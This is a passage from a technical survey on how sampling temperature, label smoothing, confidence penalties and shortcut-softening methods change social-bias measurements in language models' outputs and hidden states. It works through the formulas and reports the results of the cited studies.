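Some of the published figures must also be wrong. For codechat-bison at $T = 0.4$, reportedly 27.02% of programs had an age bias but only 21.81% had any bias at all. The figures for Claude 3 Haiku at $T = 0.6$ have the same problem, with 44.62% biased by employment status and 42.69% biased overall.

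Rabbi and colleagues conclude that social bias is a structural property of the models' weights, not an effect of sampling. The weights are the same at every temperature, but if the CodeLlama figures are right, temperature greatly affected how many biased programs the model's users would have received.

### Maths problems and Nepali stereotypes

In *DIF*, Yin and Huang (2025) looked for bias in a task where a person's identity should make no difference. They gave eight open models 1,000 multiple-choice maths problems and told them to answer as, for example, a Hispanic or a female American assistant. A model scores 100 if it is equally accurate under every identity. At each temperature, they sampled three answers to every problem and took the most common one.

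From $T = 0.2$ to $T = 1$, the scores fell for five models and rose for three, though one of the rises was only 0.3 points. Some scores fluctuated between those temperatures. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, scored 75.0 at $T = 0.4$, 53.5 at 0.6 and 62.6 at 0.8. Yin and Huang found no clear pattern and called for more research.

Their score is poorly suited to detecting small effects because it magnifies random differences. It equals 100 minus 100 times the square root of the average relative difference in accuracy from a baseline identity. If a model solves 350 problems under the baseline identity, and chance adds or removes ten correct answers under each of the others, its score drops from 100 to 83. In a separate test without sampling, only four of the eight models varied significantly more between real identities than between random strings of characters, so the other four may have had little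 bias for temperature to change.

Pandey and Chhetri (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, for stereotypes about gender, caste and ethnicity in Nepal. They asked the models how far they agreed with a stereotyped statement and with its opposite, and also gave them the opening words of sentences to complete. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the share of cases in which a model agreed more with the stereotype increased from 0.36 to 0.43, while the share of stereotyped completions stayed between 0.740 and 0.755.

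These figures come from a sample of 405 pairs of statements, and Pandey and Chhetri give no significance test for the differences between temperatures. The variation in completions is small enough to be due to chance. The increase in agreement is larger and goes against the idea that more randomness makes models less biased.

The 74% rate of stereotyped completions is doubtful. Under the published rule, a completion counts as stereotyped only if its similarity to the stereotyped sentence is above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average similarity was about 0.22, so fewer than a third of completions could have passed the threshold, and the 74% must come from some other rule. The stable rate is therefore weak evidence that temperature does not affect implicit stereotypes.

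### Survey answers that are too uniform

Temperature is more plausibly useful when the problem is too little variety. Researchers use language models to simulate how different groups would answer surveys, and the simulated answers tend to vary less than those of real respondents. Suppose 75% of a group agrees with a statement, but a model simulating that group agrees 90% of the time. Setting $T = 2$ would lower the model's figure to 75%.

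The same setting would make accurate answers wrong. If 90% of the group agrees with a second statement, and the model also gives 90%, then $T = 2$ lowers the model's figure to 75% as well. A single temperature can correct both answers only if the model is equally overconfident on each.

Matching real people's answers perfectly on every question would not be enough to make a simulated group realistic. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared simulated answers to 193 World Values Survey questions with those of real people. They sampled each question 500 times at $T = 0.9$. One set of answers came from Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, instructed to answer as a member of a particular group. Another came from OpinionGPT, whose developers had fine-tuned it on Reddit posts from such groups.

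OpinionGPT came closer to the real distribution of answers to each question. Phi-3 with instructions was slightly better at reproducing which opinions go together across groups, but neither model was close to the real pattern. Raising the temperature spreads out the answers to each question separately. It could make simulated conservatives as divided on every question as real conservatives are, without reproducing how their views on one question relate to their views on another.

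## Label smoothing and its effect on outputs and hidden layers

Label smoothing softens the answers a model learns from during training. Unlike temperature scaling, it therefore changes the model's weights and can change its hidden states. It may weaken an association, such as the one between nurses and women, depending on how much of that association remains in the softened answers.

### The smoothed target

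In ordinary training, the target for each example gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. For a language model, the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, and the correct class is the token that actually came next. Label smoothing takes a small share $a$ of the probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-a)\,y_k + \frac{a}{K}$$

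Here $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. A common choice is $a = 0.1$. With two classes, the correct one gets a target probability of 95% and the other gets 5%. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the correct token gets just over 90% and each of the others gets 0.0002%.

The training loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the model's output $p$. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, split it into two parts:

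$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-a)\,(-\log p_{\text{correct}}) + a\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) + \text{constant}$$

The first part is the ordinary loss, slightly weakened. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every class $1/K$, and the model's output. It is zero only when the model considers all classes equally likely, so it pulls every prediction towards uniformity. Nothing in it refers to gender or occupation. (Confidence penalties use the same divergence in the opposite direction.)

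Under the ordinary loss, a model can always do a little better on a training example by raising the correct logit further above the others. The second part of the smoothed loss penalizes extreme confidence, because the divergence grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero. The smoothed loss on a single example is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by $\log(1 + K(1-a)/a)$. At $a = 0.1$, this gap is 2.9 for two classes and 13.0 for 50,000.

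### What happens to a skew in the data

The same context can have different continuations. If "he" follows a context nine times as often as "she", some training examples have "he" as the correct answer and others have "she". Let $q_k$ be the share of examples in which token $k$ comes next. The average smoothed target for the context is then $(1-a)q_k + a/K$, and the average loss is lowest when the model outputs exactly that:

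$$p_k = (1-a)\,q_k + \frac{a}{K}$$

*The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022) uses this formula for translation models, where a sentence often has several good translations. The table applies it to "he" and "she" at $a = 0.1$, assuming that one of the two always comes next in the data.

| "He" to "she" in the data | Gap in the data | Split with 2 classes | Gap with 2 classes | Gap with 50,000 tokens |
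|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 59 to 41 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 90 to 10 | 2.20 | 86 to 14 | 1.82 | 2.20 |
| 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 94 to 6 | 2.77 | 4.59 |
| 99.9 to 0.1 | 6.91 | 95 to 5 | 2.93 | 6.90 |

With two classes, smoothing shrinks large log-odds gaps by a larger percentage than small ones, whereas temperature divides all gaps by the same number. Smoothing reduces the gap by 10% for the 60/40 split and by 40% for the 99/1 split, so the strongest stereotypes appear to improve most. Like temperature, it shrinks factual gaps as well as stereotypical ones.

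With a vocabulary of 50,000, label smoothing leaves a 9-to-1 preference for one pronoun over another almost unchanged. It reduces each pronoun's probability by 10%, which preserves their ratio, and then adds 0.0002 percentage points to each. That addition matters only for very rare words. If "he" had a probability of 0.0009% and "she" 0.0001%, the ratio would fall to about 3.5 to 1.

The result again depends on the choice of bias score. The difference P("he") − P("she") falls by exactly 10% whatever the number of classes, because the added $a/K$ cancels. An evaluator using this score would record a modest improvement even if the language model's log-odds gap had not changed.

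Smoothing also preserves rankings, because it multiplies every probability by the same positive number and adds the same constant. The most likely word stays the most likely, and the occupations keep their order from most male to most female. Anyone who knows $a$ and $K$ can recover the original probabilities by subtracting $a/K$ and dividing by $1-a$.

A model that produces these ideal outputs must still hold the association between occupation and pronoun in its hidden states, unless $a$ is 1 and the targets contain no information. Suppose a two-class model matches its smoothed targets, giving "he" 86% after "engineer" and 14% after "nurse". Both contexts share the same readout weights, so their final hidden states must differ along the direction that separates "he" from "she".

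In practice, developers cannot raise $a$ very far. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) tried values from 0 to 0.2 on a multilingual language model that classified sentences by difficulty. The best value was 0.1, and predictions got worse from 0.15 upwards. At 0.2, a two-class model would only turn a 90/10 skew into 82/18. Some image classifiers work with much higher values. Müller and colleagues found that one network's accuracy kept improving up to 0.6. At that value, a two-class model would still favor "he" by 66 to 34.

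### How real models differ from the ideal

Liang and colleagues tested whether arithmetic on the outputs could undo smoothing. Their translation models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and used $a = 0.1$, which multiplies the probability of each likely token by about 0.9. Over 30 tokens, this reduces a translation's probability to about 4% of what it would have been without smoothing. For each source sentence, they added up the model's probabilities for its 200 best translations and compared the sum with how often the human reference translation was among them.

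For English-to-German translation, the reference was among the 200 in 13.6% of cases. A model trained without smoothing gave the 200 a total probability of 9.7%, and the smoothed model gave them 3.1%. Subtracting the theoretically correct constant, $a/K$, from the smoothed model's probabilities raised the total to 6.7%. Subtracting ten times as much raised it to 9.6%, close to the unsmoothed model's total. The trained model did not match the ideal formula exactly, but subtracting a constant from its probabilities reversed most of the drop caused by smoothing.

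Xia and colleagues found that smoothing has a more harmful effect on how confident a model is when it is wrong. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds a downward push on the logit of the predicted class. On average, the push equals $a$ times the difference between the probability that the prediction is right and $1/K$, so it is strongest on predictions that are probably correct and weakest on probable mistakes. This can change which predictions a model is most confident about, because real models fit some examples much better than others. It would not do so if the model fitted all its data perfectly.

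In tests on image classifiers and on models that label each part of a street scene, label smoothing made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones by confidence. When the image classifiers could answer only where their expected error was at most 1%, those trained with label smoothing answered almost nothing. In one street scene, models trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of a sidewalk for road, but the smoothed model did so with far higher confidence.

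The mechanism could also affect social bias, which Xia and colleagues did not study. For example, a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies might mistake a male nurse for a surgeon. Smoothing would lower its confidence on the many stereotypical biographies it classifies correctly, but could leave it comparatively confident in its stereotyped mistakes.

### Tighter clusters in the last hidden layer

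The argument so far has concerned pronouns, which the model learns to predict. Smoothing might affect information that is not part of the answer differently. The main evidence comes from image classifiers. Müller and colleagues examined their penultimate layer, which produces the final hidden state $x$.

Each class $k$ has a row of readout weights $w_k$, which they treat as a template for the class. The logit $x \cdot w_k$ is related to the squared distance between the hidden state and the template:

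$$\|x - w_k\|^2 = x\cdot x - 2\,x\cdot w_k + w_k\cdot w_k$$

The first term is the same for every class and the last is usually similar across classes, so a higher logit means a shorter distance. Label smoothing encourages a fixed difference between the correct logit and each of the others, so it pulls each hidden state close to the correct class's template and equally far from the other templates.

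To see this, Müller and colleagues picked three classes at a time and projected the hidden states onto the plane through the three classes' templates. Images of airplanes, cars and birds formed broad clusters after ordinary training and tight ones after label smoothing. When the classes were two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench, ordinary training left a continuous range between the poodles and the tench, so one could measure how much a given poodle looked like a tench. Label smoothing almost erased this information.

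The loss showed up in distillation, where a student network learns from a teacher network's output probabilities, which hint at which wrong answers are nearly right. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout, another way to limit overfitting, had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%.

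They also estimated how much information the difference between two logits carried about which training image the network had been given. Late in training, this fell to slightly above one bit for the network trained with label smoothing, just enough to tell which of two classes the image belongs to.

However, the clusters were tight only for training images. In one of the larger networks, images outside the training set spread out from their cluster towards the center. A test for bias that used only training examples could therefore find less information than one that used new examples.

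Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, measured the same tendency as neural collapse, a pattern that appears when classifiers train for a long time. It has three main signs:

- Hidden states within a class converge on the class average.
- The class averages spread out until they are all equally far apart.
- Each class's readout row lines up with its average hidden state.

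In networks trained on three image datasets, label smoothing produced tighter, more evenly spaced clusters than ordinary training, and did so sooner. Their alignment with the readout was about the same under both methods.

Language models do not meet the conditions for this geometry. The image datasets had the same number of examples of every class, while some words are thousands of times more common than others. Müller and colleagues note that their translation model had about 30,000 tokens but only 512 hidden dimensions, too few for all the templates to be equally far apart. The model also predicted only about 80% of the training tokens correctly. Its hidden states still formed tighter clusters with smoothing, so the tendency carries over to language, but presumably in a weaker form.

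### How far back the changes reach

An association that label smoothing removes from the last layer might remain in earlier ones. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers with nine losses, including the standard one and label smoothing, and compared the networks layer by layer.

The individual numbers in a hidden state cannot be compared directly between two networks, because each network arranges its information in its own way. Kornblith and colleagues therefore used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares relations between examples. They showed both networks the same $n$ images. For each network, they built an $n \times n$ table of how similarly it represented every pair of images. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

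$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{vec}(\mathrm{cov}\,X)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(\mathrm{cov}\,Y)}{\|\mathrm{cov}\,X\|\;\|\mathrm{cov}\,Y\|}$$

$X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' hidden states, with one row per image, and "vec" turns a table into one long list. The result is 1 if the pattern of similarities between images is the same in both networks, even if one network's hidden states are a rotated or enlarged version of the other's.

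Networks trained with different losses were very similar through most of their depth and differed consistently only in about the last third. The earlier layers could still differ in particular pieces of information, because CKA averages over everything a layer represents, and a single direction, such as the one for gender, could change without much effect on the score.

Kornblith and colleagues then froze the networks and trained simple classifiers on their final hidden states to recognise new categories, such as types of food or models of car. Probes for bias work in a similar way. Smoothing had raised accuracy on the original task from 77.0% to 77.6%, but the hidden states of networks trained with smoothing did worse on seven of the eight new tasks. Accuracy fell most for cars, from 60.3% to 54.8%, and by less than two percentage points on several other tasks. The exception was cat and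 dog breeds, most of which were already classes in the original task.

Retraining the whole network on each new task removed the difference. Average accuracy was 86.2% after ordinary training and 86.3% after smoothing. Smoothing had made some details harder to read from the last layer, but the retrained networks learned to use them as easily as networks trained without smoothing.

No one has shown that the CKA pattern from image networks also holds for language models. If it does, label smoothing mostly affects layers after those where gender associations form, since Trinley and colleagues found these associations by layer 8 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

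### From image classes to gender

The effect of label smoothing on gender information in a classifier's hidden states should depend on how gender relates to the correct label. If a classifier sorted biographies into nurses and surgeons, and both occupations had equal numbers of men and women, gender would be variation within a class. Smoothing tends to compress such variation, so gender might be harder to recover with a probe.

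In real data, most nurses are women, so gender helps the classifier predict the occupation when the rest of a biography leaves it unclear. The smoothed targets retain this pattern. If being a woman raises the probability of "nurse" by 20 percentage points in the data, it raises the ideal smoothed output by 18 points. Smoothing therefore does not push the network to discard information about gender. More generally, it is least likely to erase attributes correlated with the answer, which are the ones that matter most for bias.

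Smoothing looks more favorable in an intermediate case, when the biography alone is enough to determine the occupation and gender is correlated with the answer but adds nothing to it. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, calls such a factor redundant and gives the example of the green background usually found behind cows, whose shape is enough to identify them. Kudo argues that smoothing works like an information bottleneck, a method that keeps what a model needs to predict the answer and discards other information about the input. In Kudo's experiments, smoothing made models less sensitive to redundant factors.

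This result may not extend to pronouns or to hidden states. The theory assumes that each input has only one correct answer, which is false when "The engineer said that" continues with "he" in one text and "she" in another. Kudo also treats smoothing as compressing the model's output, so gender could have no effect on a network's answers and still be encoded in its earlier layers.

No published study appears to have measured social bias in hidden states with and without uniform label smoothing. Researchers could do this simply by fine-tuning the same model twice on the same biographies, once without smoothing ($a = 0$) and once with it ($a = 0.1$), and then probing both versions for the association between gender and occupation. They would need to probe with biographies from outside the training set, because the clusters in Müller and colleagues' networks were tightest on training examples.

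### Collapsed representations and fairer language models

One result seems to suggest that smoothing could reduce bias after all, if smoothing causes neural collapse and debiased models are more collapsed. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared BERT, a 2018 language model, with three versions of it that other researchers had debiased by different methods. The paper scored each model on four measures of neural collapse, using 425 gendered words.

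Only one of the four measures improved in all three debiased models. It measures how consistently a word's readout row lines up with the average hidden state from which the model should predict that word. The tightness of the clusters and the spacing between them each improved in one model and worsened in the other two.

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the debiased models with an extra loss term that rewards consistent alignment. This is better evidence than the comparison because they changed the alignment themselves and measured the effect. One test was WinoBias, in which a model must work out which person a pronoun refers to. The best of the three models had scored 23.7 points higher on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on those that did not, and the extra term cut this difference to 16.9. On a second test, the same model had preferred stereotyped words to anti-stereotyped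 ones in 56.9% of cases, and this fell to 55.4%, where 50% would be neutral. The other two models also improved on both tests, by smaller amounts.

This does little to support label smoothing. In the image experiments of Guo, Ross and colleagues, smoothing made each cluster tighter and spread the clusters apart, but left their alignment with the readout about the same. Xu and colleagues define alignment somewhat differently, but on the available evidence smoothing strengthens the kinds of collapse that did not track fairness, but not the one that did. Xu and colleagues also measured fairness through the models' outputs, so their results don't show whether the hidden states for occupation words still encoded gender.

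### Different amounts of smoothing for different classes

A developer can also smooth some answers more than others instead of smoothing them all equally. Zhao, Chen and colleagues did this in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) for image classifiers trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause mistakes. Such classifiers resist attacks well on some classes and badly on others.

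They first moved 20% of the probability away from the correct answer for every class. They then moved only 5% for the hard classes and 35% for the easy ones, so that the network got a stronger signal on the classes it got wrong most often. Accuracy under attack on the two hardest classes rose from 24% to 30% and from 31% to 39%, while the average over all classes hardly changed.

Fairness here means equal treatment of image categories, not of groups of people. But applied to pronouns, smoothing each class by a different amount can change the model's top choice, which uniform smoothing cannot do. Suppose smoothing in a two-class model moves 35% of the target probability from "he" to "she" when "he" is correct, and 5% from "she" to "he" when "she" is correct. If $q$ is the share of "he" in the data, the ideal output probability for "he" becomes $0.05 + 0.6q$. A 60/40 preference for "he" in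 the data then becomes a 59/41 preference for "she" in the output.

The association still survives. An occupation with 90% "he" in the data would get 59% from the model, and one with 10% would get 11%. All the occupations would stay in the same order. If the data had 93% "he" after "The man said that", the model would also give it only about 61%. Smoothing by class can correct a general preference for one pronoun, but not the link between pronouns and particular occupations.

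### Calibration, from image classifiers to large language models

Label smoothing has a better record on calibration than on bias. Müller and colleagues compared label smoothing with temperature scaling on three tasks. The table gives the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | No correction | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 100 classes | 15.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
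| Images, 1,000 classes | 7.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| English–German translation | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Label smoothing and temperature scaling calibrate a model almost equally well, but temperature scaling leaves the hidden states unchanged, while label smoothing visibly rearranges them. We therefore can't tell from good calibration whether a model's hidden states have changed.

Liang and colleagues, by contrast, found that their translation models trained with label smoothing were badly underconfident. The two results are compatible because Müller and colleagues measured confidence in single tokens, while Liang and colleagues measured it in whole translations, where small reductions at every token add up.

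Instruction tuning is the stage at which a language model learns to follow requests. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that it makes models overconfident. They tuned three open models on three datasets, with and without label smoothing at $a = 0.1$. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, smoothing reduced the calibration error of Llama 3 8B from 5.0 to 1.2 points with one of the datasets, and that of Mistral 7B from 9.6 to 2.8. Accuracy changed by about one point at most.

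They also found that smoothing helped less in the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They attribute this to the size of the hidden states, because a model with short hidden states and a large vocabulary has difficulty becoming very confident, and smoothing corrects only overconfidence. Memory use may be one reason developers have not used smoothing much at this stage. Software can compute the ordinary loss without storing a score for every token in the vocabulary, but the fastest existing software for this did not support smoothing, so Huang, Lu and Zeng wrote their own.

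*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to as many as 42 languages. Its results for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on one exam with four options per question show how smoothing affects the outputs. Entropy is highest, at 2 bits, when the model assigns equal probability to all four options.

| Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy | Entropy (bits) | Calibration error (points) |
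|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 32.6% | 1.79 | 5.1 |
| Tuned without smoothing | 37.2% | 0.95 | 31.7 |
| Tuned with smoothing | 37.0% | 1.67 | 4.4 |

The answers became much less extreme than the ideal formula predicts, since with a vocabulary as large as this model's, the ratio between two likely tokens should barely change. A plausible explanation is that ordinary tuning makes a model much more confident than the frequencies in the data justify, and smoothing prevents most of this excess. If so, a smoothed model could score as less biased than an unsmoothed one simply because tuning had not exaggerated its stereotypes, even though it still had the ones it learned in pretraining.

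Neither of these studies measured social bias or established what smoothing does to a large language model's hidden states. Huang, Lu and Zeng argue from theory that smoothing can lead a model to learn more diverse features, and they give this as a reason for the better calibration. That is hard to reconcile with the tight clusters and lost detail that Müller and colleagues saw in image classifiers. If Huang, Lu and Zeng are right, smoothing might make gender easier to recover from a language model's hidden states while making its output probabilities look more balanced.

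## Confidence penalties, general and aimed at biased examples

A confidence penalty leaves the training answers unchanged but penalizes the model for predicting them too confidently. The general version treats all confident predictions alike. Later versions target predictions whose confidence probably comes from a shortcut or the name of a social group, and these versions can change which answer a model prefers.

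### The loss and its relation to label smoothing

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtracted a multiple $b$ of the output entropy from the ordinary training loss:

$$L = -\log p_{\text{correct}} - b\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With $K$ classes, the entropy $H(p)$ is at most $\log K$. The idea of a confidence penalty came from reinforcement learning, where an entropy bonus keeps a system trying different actions. Pereyra and colleagues used the penalty to limit overfitting.

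On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, the confidence penalty lowered an LSTM's perplexity from 78.4 to 74.7, while label smoothing lowered it only to 76.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. In English-to-German translation, the penalty raised BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation, from 21.2 to 22.5. When the network also used dropout, BLEU was 23.4 with or without the penalty. None of these experiments measured social bias.

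Label smoothing and the confidence penalty both pull the output $p$ towards the uniform distribution $u$, but they measure the distance in opposite directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k - \log K \quad \text{(label smoothing)}$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \log K - H(p) \quad \text{(confidence penalty)}$$

The smoothing term has no upper limit, but the confidence penalty can never exceed $\log K$, so a model can give a word almost zero probability and incur only a limited penalty.

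Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, placed both in one family with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$J_\alpha(u\,\|\,p) = \frac{H\big((1-\alpha)u + \alpha p\big) - (1-\alpha)H(u) - \alpha H(p)}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the confidence penalty, and as it approaches 1, it becomes label smoothing. Meister and colleagues trained translation models across the whole range. Translation quality depended much more on the trained model's entropy than on $\alpha$. On one German-to-English dataset, models scored 37.5 BLEU with a well-tuned confidence penalty, 37.2 with well-tuned label smoothing, and 35.7 with neither.

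### What the penalty does to a skew in the data

The choice between the two matters more for bias scores. Let $q_k$ be the share of training examples in which token $k$ follows a given context. To find the output with the lowest average loss, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each $p_k$ to zero:

$$-\frac{q_k}{p_k} + b(\log p_k + 1) + \lambda = 0$$

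Multiplying by $p_k$ and summing over all tokens gives $\lambda = 1 + bH(p) - b$, and therefore

$$q_k = p_k\big[1 + b\,(\log p_k + H(p))\big]$$

With only two options, this reduces to $q = p + b\,p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $q$ is the share of "he" in the data and $p$ is its share in the output.

| "He" to "she" in the data | Gap in the data | Split at $b=0.1$ | Gap at $b=0.1$ | Split at $b=1$ | Gap at $b=1$ |
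|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 59 to 41 | 0.37 | 55 to 45 | 0.20 |
| 90 to 10 | 2.20 | 88 to 12 | 1.98 | 71 to 29 | 0.91 |
| 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 98 to 2 | 4.08 | 77 to 23 | 1.23 |
| 99.9 to 0.1 | 6.91 | 99.8 to 0.2 | 5.99 | 78 to 22 | 1.27 |

At $b = 0.1$, the confidence penalty reduces each log-odds gap by 9% to 13%, much like a temperature of 1.1. Label smoothing at $a = 0.1$ reduces extreme gaps far more, cutting the largest in the table from 6.91 to 2.93. At $b = 1$, the confidence penalty also compresses extremes, so a 99-to-1 stereotype and a 99.9-to-0.1 stereotype end up with almost the same gap.

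The penalty never changes the order of the options, because the right-hand side of the formula increases with $p_k$ wherever it is not negative. A token that is more common in the data is therefore also more likely in the output. As with label smoothing, anyone who knows the strength of the penalty can recover the original skew, and if the pronoun splits for "engineer" and "nurse" differ, their final hidden states must still differ too.

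The penalty depends only on the probabilities, so it applies to prejudices and facts alike. Suppose the data had the same pronoun splits that GPT-2 produced, with 88% "she" after "The nurse said that" and 93% "he" after "The man said that". At $b = 1$, the ideal output would be 70% "she" for the nurse and 73% "he" for the man.

With a large vocabulary, the penalty also moves probability to irrelevant words. Suppose a context is followed by "he" 90% of the time and "she" 10% of the time, and never by any of 50,000 other tokens. The ideal output at $b = 0.1$ is then 73% "he", 10% "she" and 17% everything else. The difference P("he") − P("she") falls by a fifth, from 0.80 to 0.64, but the log-odds gap falls by only 8%.

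Meister and colleagues grouped their translation models by entropy and sampled words at random from each model's probabilities. BLEU fell from 26.0 in the lowest-entropy group to 1.5 in the highest. When the models always chose the most likely word, the same two groups scored 32.8 and 33.1. The highest-entropy models still ranked good words first, but they assigned so much probability to unsuitable words that sampling produced almost nothing usable.

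Some recent work penalizes high entropy instead. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, fine-tuned language models to produce more concentrated probabilities and found that this improved accuracy in mathematics and programming. Ordinary training rewards only the solution in the data and doesn't control how much of the remaining probability goes to wrong answers. The paper did not test social bias, but the formula predicts that reversing the sign of $b$ would widen a skew. With two options and $b = -0.1$, a 90/10 split becomes 92/8.

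### Softening only the examples with a shortcut

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, applied the idea to dataset bias and called their method confidence regularization. One shortcut they targeted occurs in natural language inference, where models learn to assume that two sentences that share many words probably mean the same thing. Such a model may conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor.

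The method has four steps:

1. Train a weak model that sees only the shortcut, such as the proportion of shared words. For each training example, record the probability $w$ it gives to the correct label. A high $w$ means the shortcut is enough to get the answer.
2. Train a teacher, here BERT, on the task in the usual way, and record its output probabilities $\hat p$ for every training example.
3. Soften the teacher's probabilities according to $w$:

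$$S_j = \frac{\hat p_j^{\,1-w}}{\sum_k \hat p_k^{\,1-w}}$$

4. Train a student with the same architecture as the teacher, using the softened probabilities as its targets.

The third step applies temperature scaling to the teacher's prediction for each example. The temperature is $1/(1-w)$, where $w$ is the probability the weak model gives the correct label. Suppose the teacher gives the three labels 98%, 1% and 1%. If $w$ is 80%, the temperature is 5 and the target becomes 56%, 22% and 22%. If $w$ is 10%, the target stays close to the teacher's prediction, at 97%, 1.6% and 1.6%.

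The student never receives $w$. To match its targets, it has to be less confident when the shortcut is present than when it is absent, which may require detecting the shortcut. This could help explain why Mendelson and Belinkov later found that confidence regularization makes a dataset bias easier to extract from the hidden states.

*Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduced SoftLE, a method that removes the need to know the shortcut in advance. It uses high confidence in the teacher as a sign that an example contains a shortcut. If the teacher is more than 90% confident, SoftLE calculates a "shortcut degree" $s$ from that confidence and moves this share of the label to an extra dummy class, so the label (0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1 − $s$, 0, $s$). SoftLE drops the dummy class after training.

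High confidence is a crude sign that a model is using a shortcut, because the example may simply be easy. On FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence, the teacher model was over 90% confident on more than nine in ten ordinary examples and on about eight in ten examples from test sets designed to defeat the shortcut.

The SoftLE loss for a softened example can be split into two parts. Let $p_c$ be the probability of the correct class, $p_d$ that of the dummy class, and $\tilde p_c = p_c/(1-p_d)$ the probability of the correct class once the dummy is dropped:

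$$-(1-s)\log p_c - s\log p_d = (1-s)(-\log \tilde p_c) + \big[-(1-s)\log(1-p_d) - s\log p_d\big]$$

The first part is the ordinary loss with less weight on suspected shortcut examples. The second trains the student to predict $s$. SoftLE therefore trains the student to recognize suspected shortcuts, then discards the output used for that prediction. If the student learns to predict $s$ well, its final hidden state must contain the information needed to do so.

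### Accuracy on ordinary and challenge data

Both teams tested BERT on ordinary data and on challenge sets where the shortcut gives wrong answers. MNLI is a standard inference dataset, and HANS, its challenge set, contains sentence pairs that share many words but often differ in meaning. The two Symmetric sets are the challenge sets for FEVER, where models tend to judge a claim by its wording without using the evidence. The table gives accuracy in percent.

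| Test set | BERT, Utama and colleagues | With confidence regularization | BERT, He and colleagues | With SoftLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ordinary) | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 81.2 |
| HANS (challenge) | 61.1 | 69.1 | 62.4 | 68.1 |
| FEVER (ordinary) | 85.8 | 86.4 | 85.6 | 87.5 |
| Symmetric 1 (challenge) | 57.9 | 60.5 | 55.1 | 60.3 |
| Symmetric 2 (challenge) | 64.4 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 66.9 |

Temperature scaling after training could not have produced these gains, because it leaves accuracy unchanged. Training on selectively softened targets changed how the student answered new examples. Product-of-experts, which makes the model learn mainly from examples the weak model gets wrong, did equally well on HANS (69.2%) but lost 1.6 points on MNLI's ordinary test set.

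Part of the improvement did not depend on identifying shortcuts. When Utama and colleagues trained a student on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities, HANS accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. Giving less weight to shortcut examples, without using the teacher's full probabilities, raised it to 65.3%. The complete method raised it to 69.1%.

The method worked much less well for detecting duplicate questions on Quora. On challenge pairs that share most of their words but are not duplicates, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 19.8%, while accuracy on ordinary duplicate pairs fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. The weak model gave the correct answer a probability above 80% for 53% of the Quora training examples, compared with 12% for MNLI. Most of the softened targets were therefore close to uniform, which left the student with little to learn from.

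Social stereotypes could cause the same problem. If nearly every sentence about nurses in the training data used "she", a weak model given only the occupation would predict the pronoun correctly in most of them, leaving few examples unsoftened. Neither team tested social bias or examined hidden states.

### Equalizing chosen words

For social bias, a more direct approach is to choose the words or contexts that should be treated alike and penalize any difference. Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, added the average size of the log-odds gap over $G$ pairs of words, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress", to the training loss:

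$$L_B = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left|\log\frac{p(f_i)}{p(m_i)}\right|$$

In a small LSTM trained on about 8 million tokens of news, using this term at full weight reduced the average gap after prompts like "The doctor is a" from 1.447 to 0.000 and raised perplexity only from 117.8 to 121.0.

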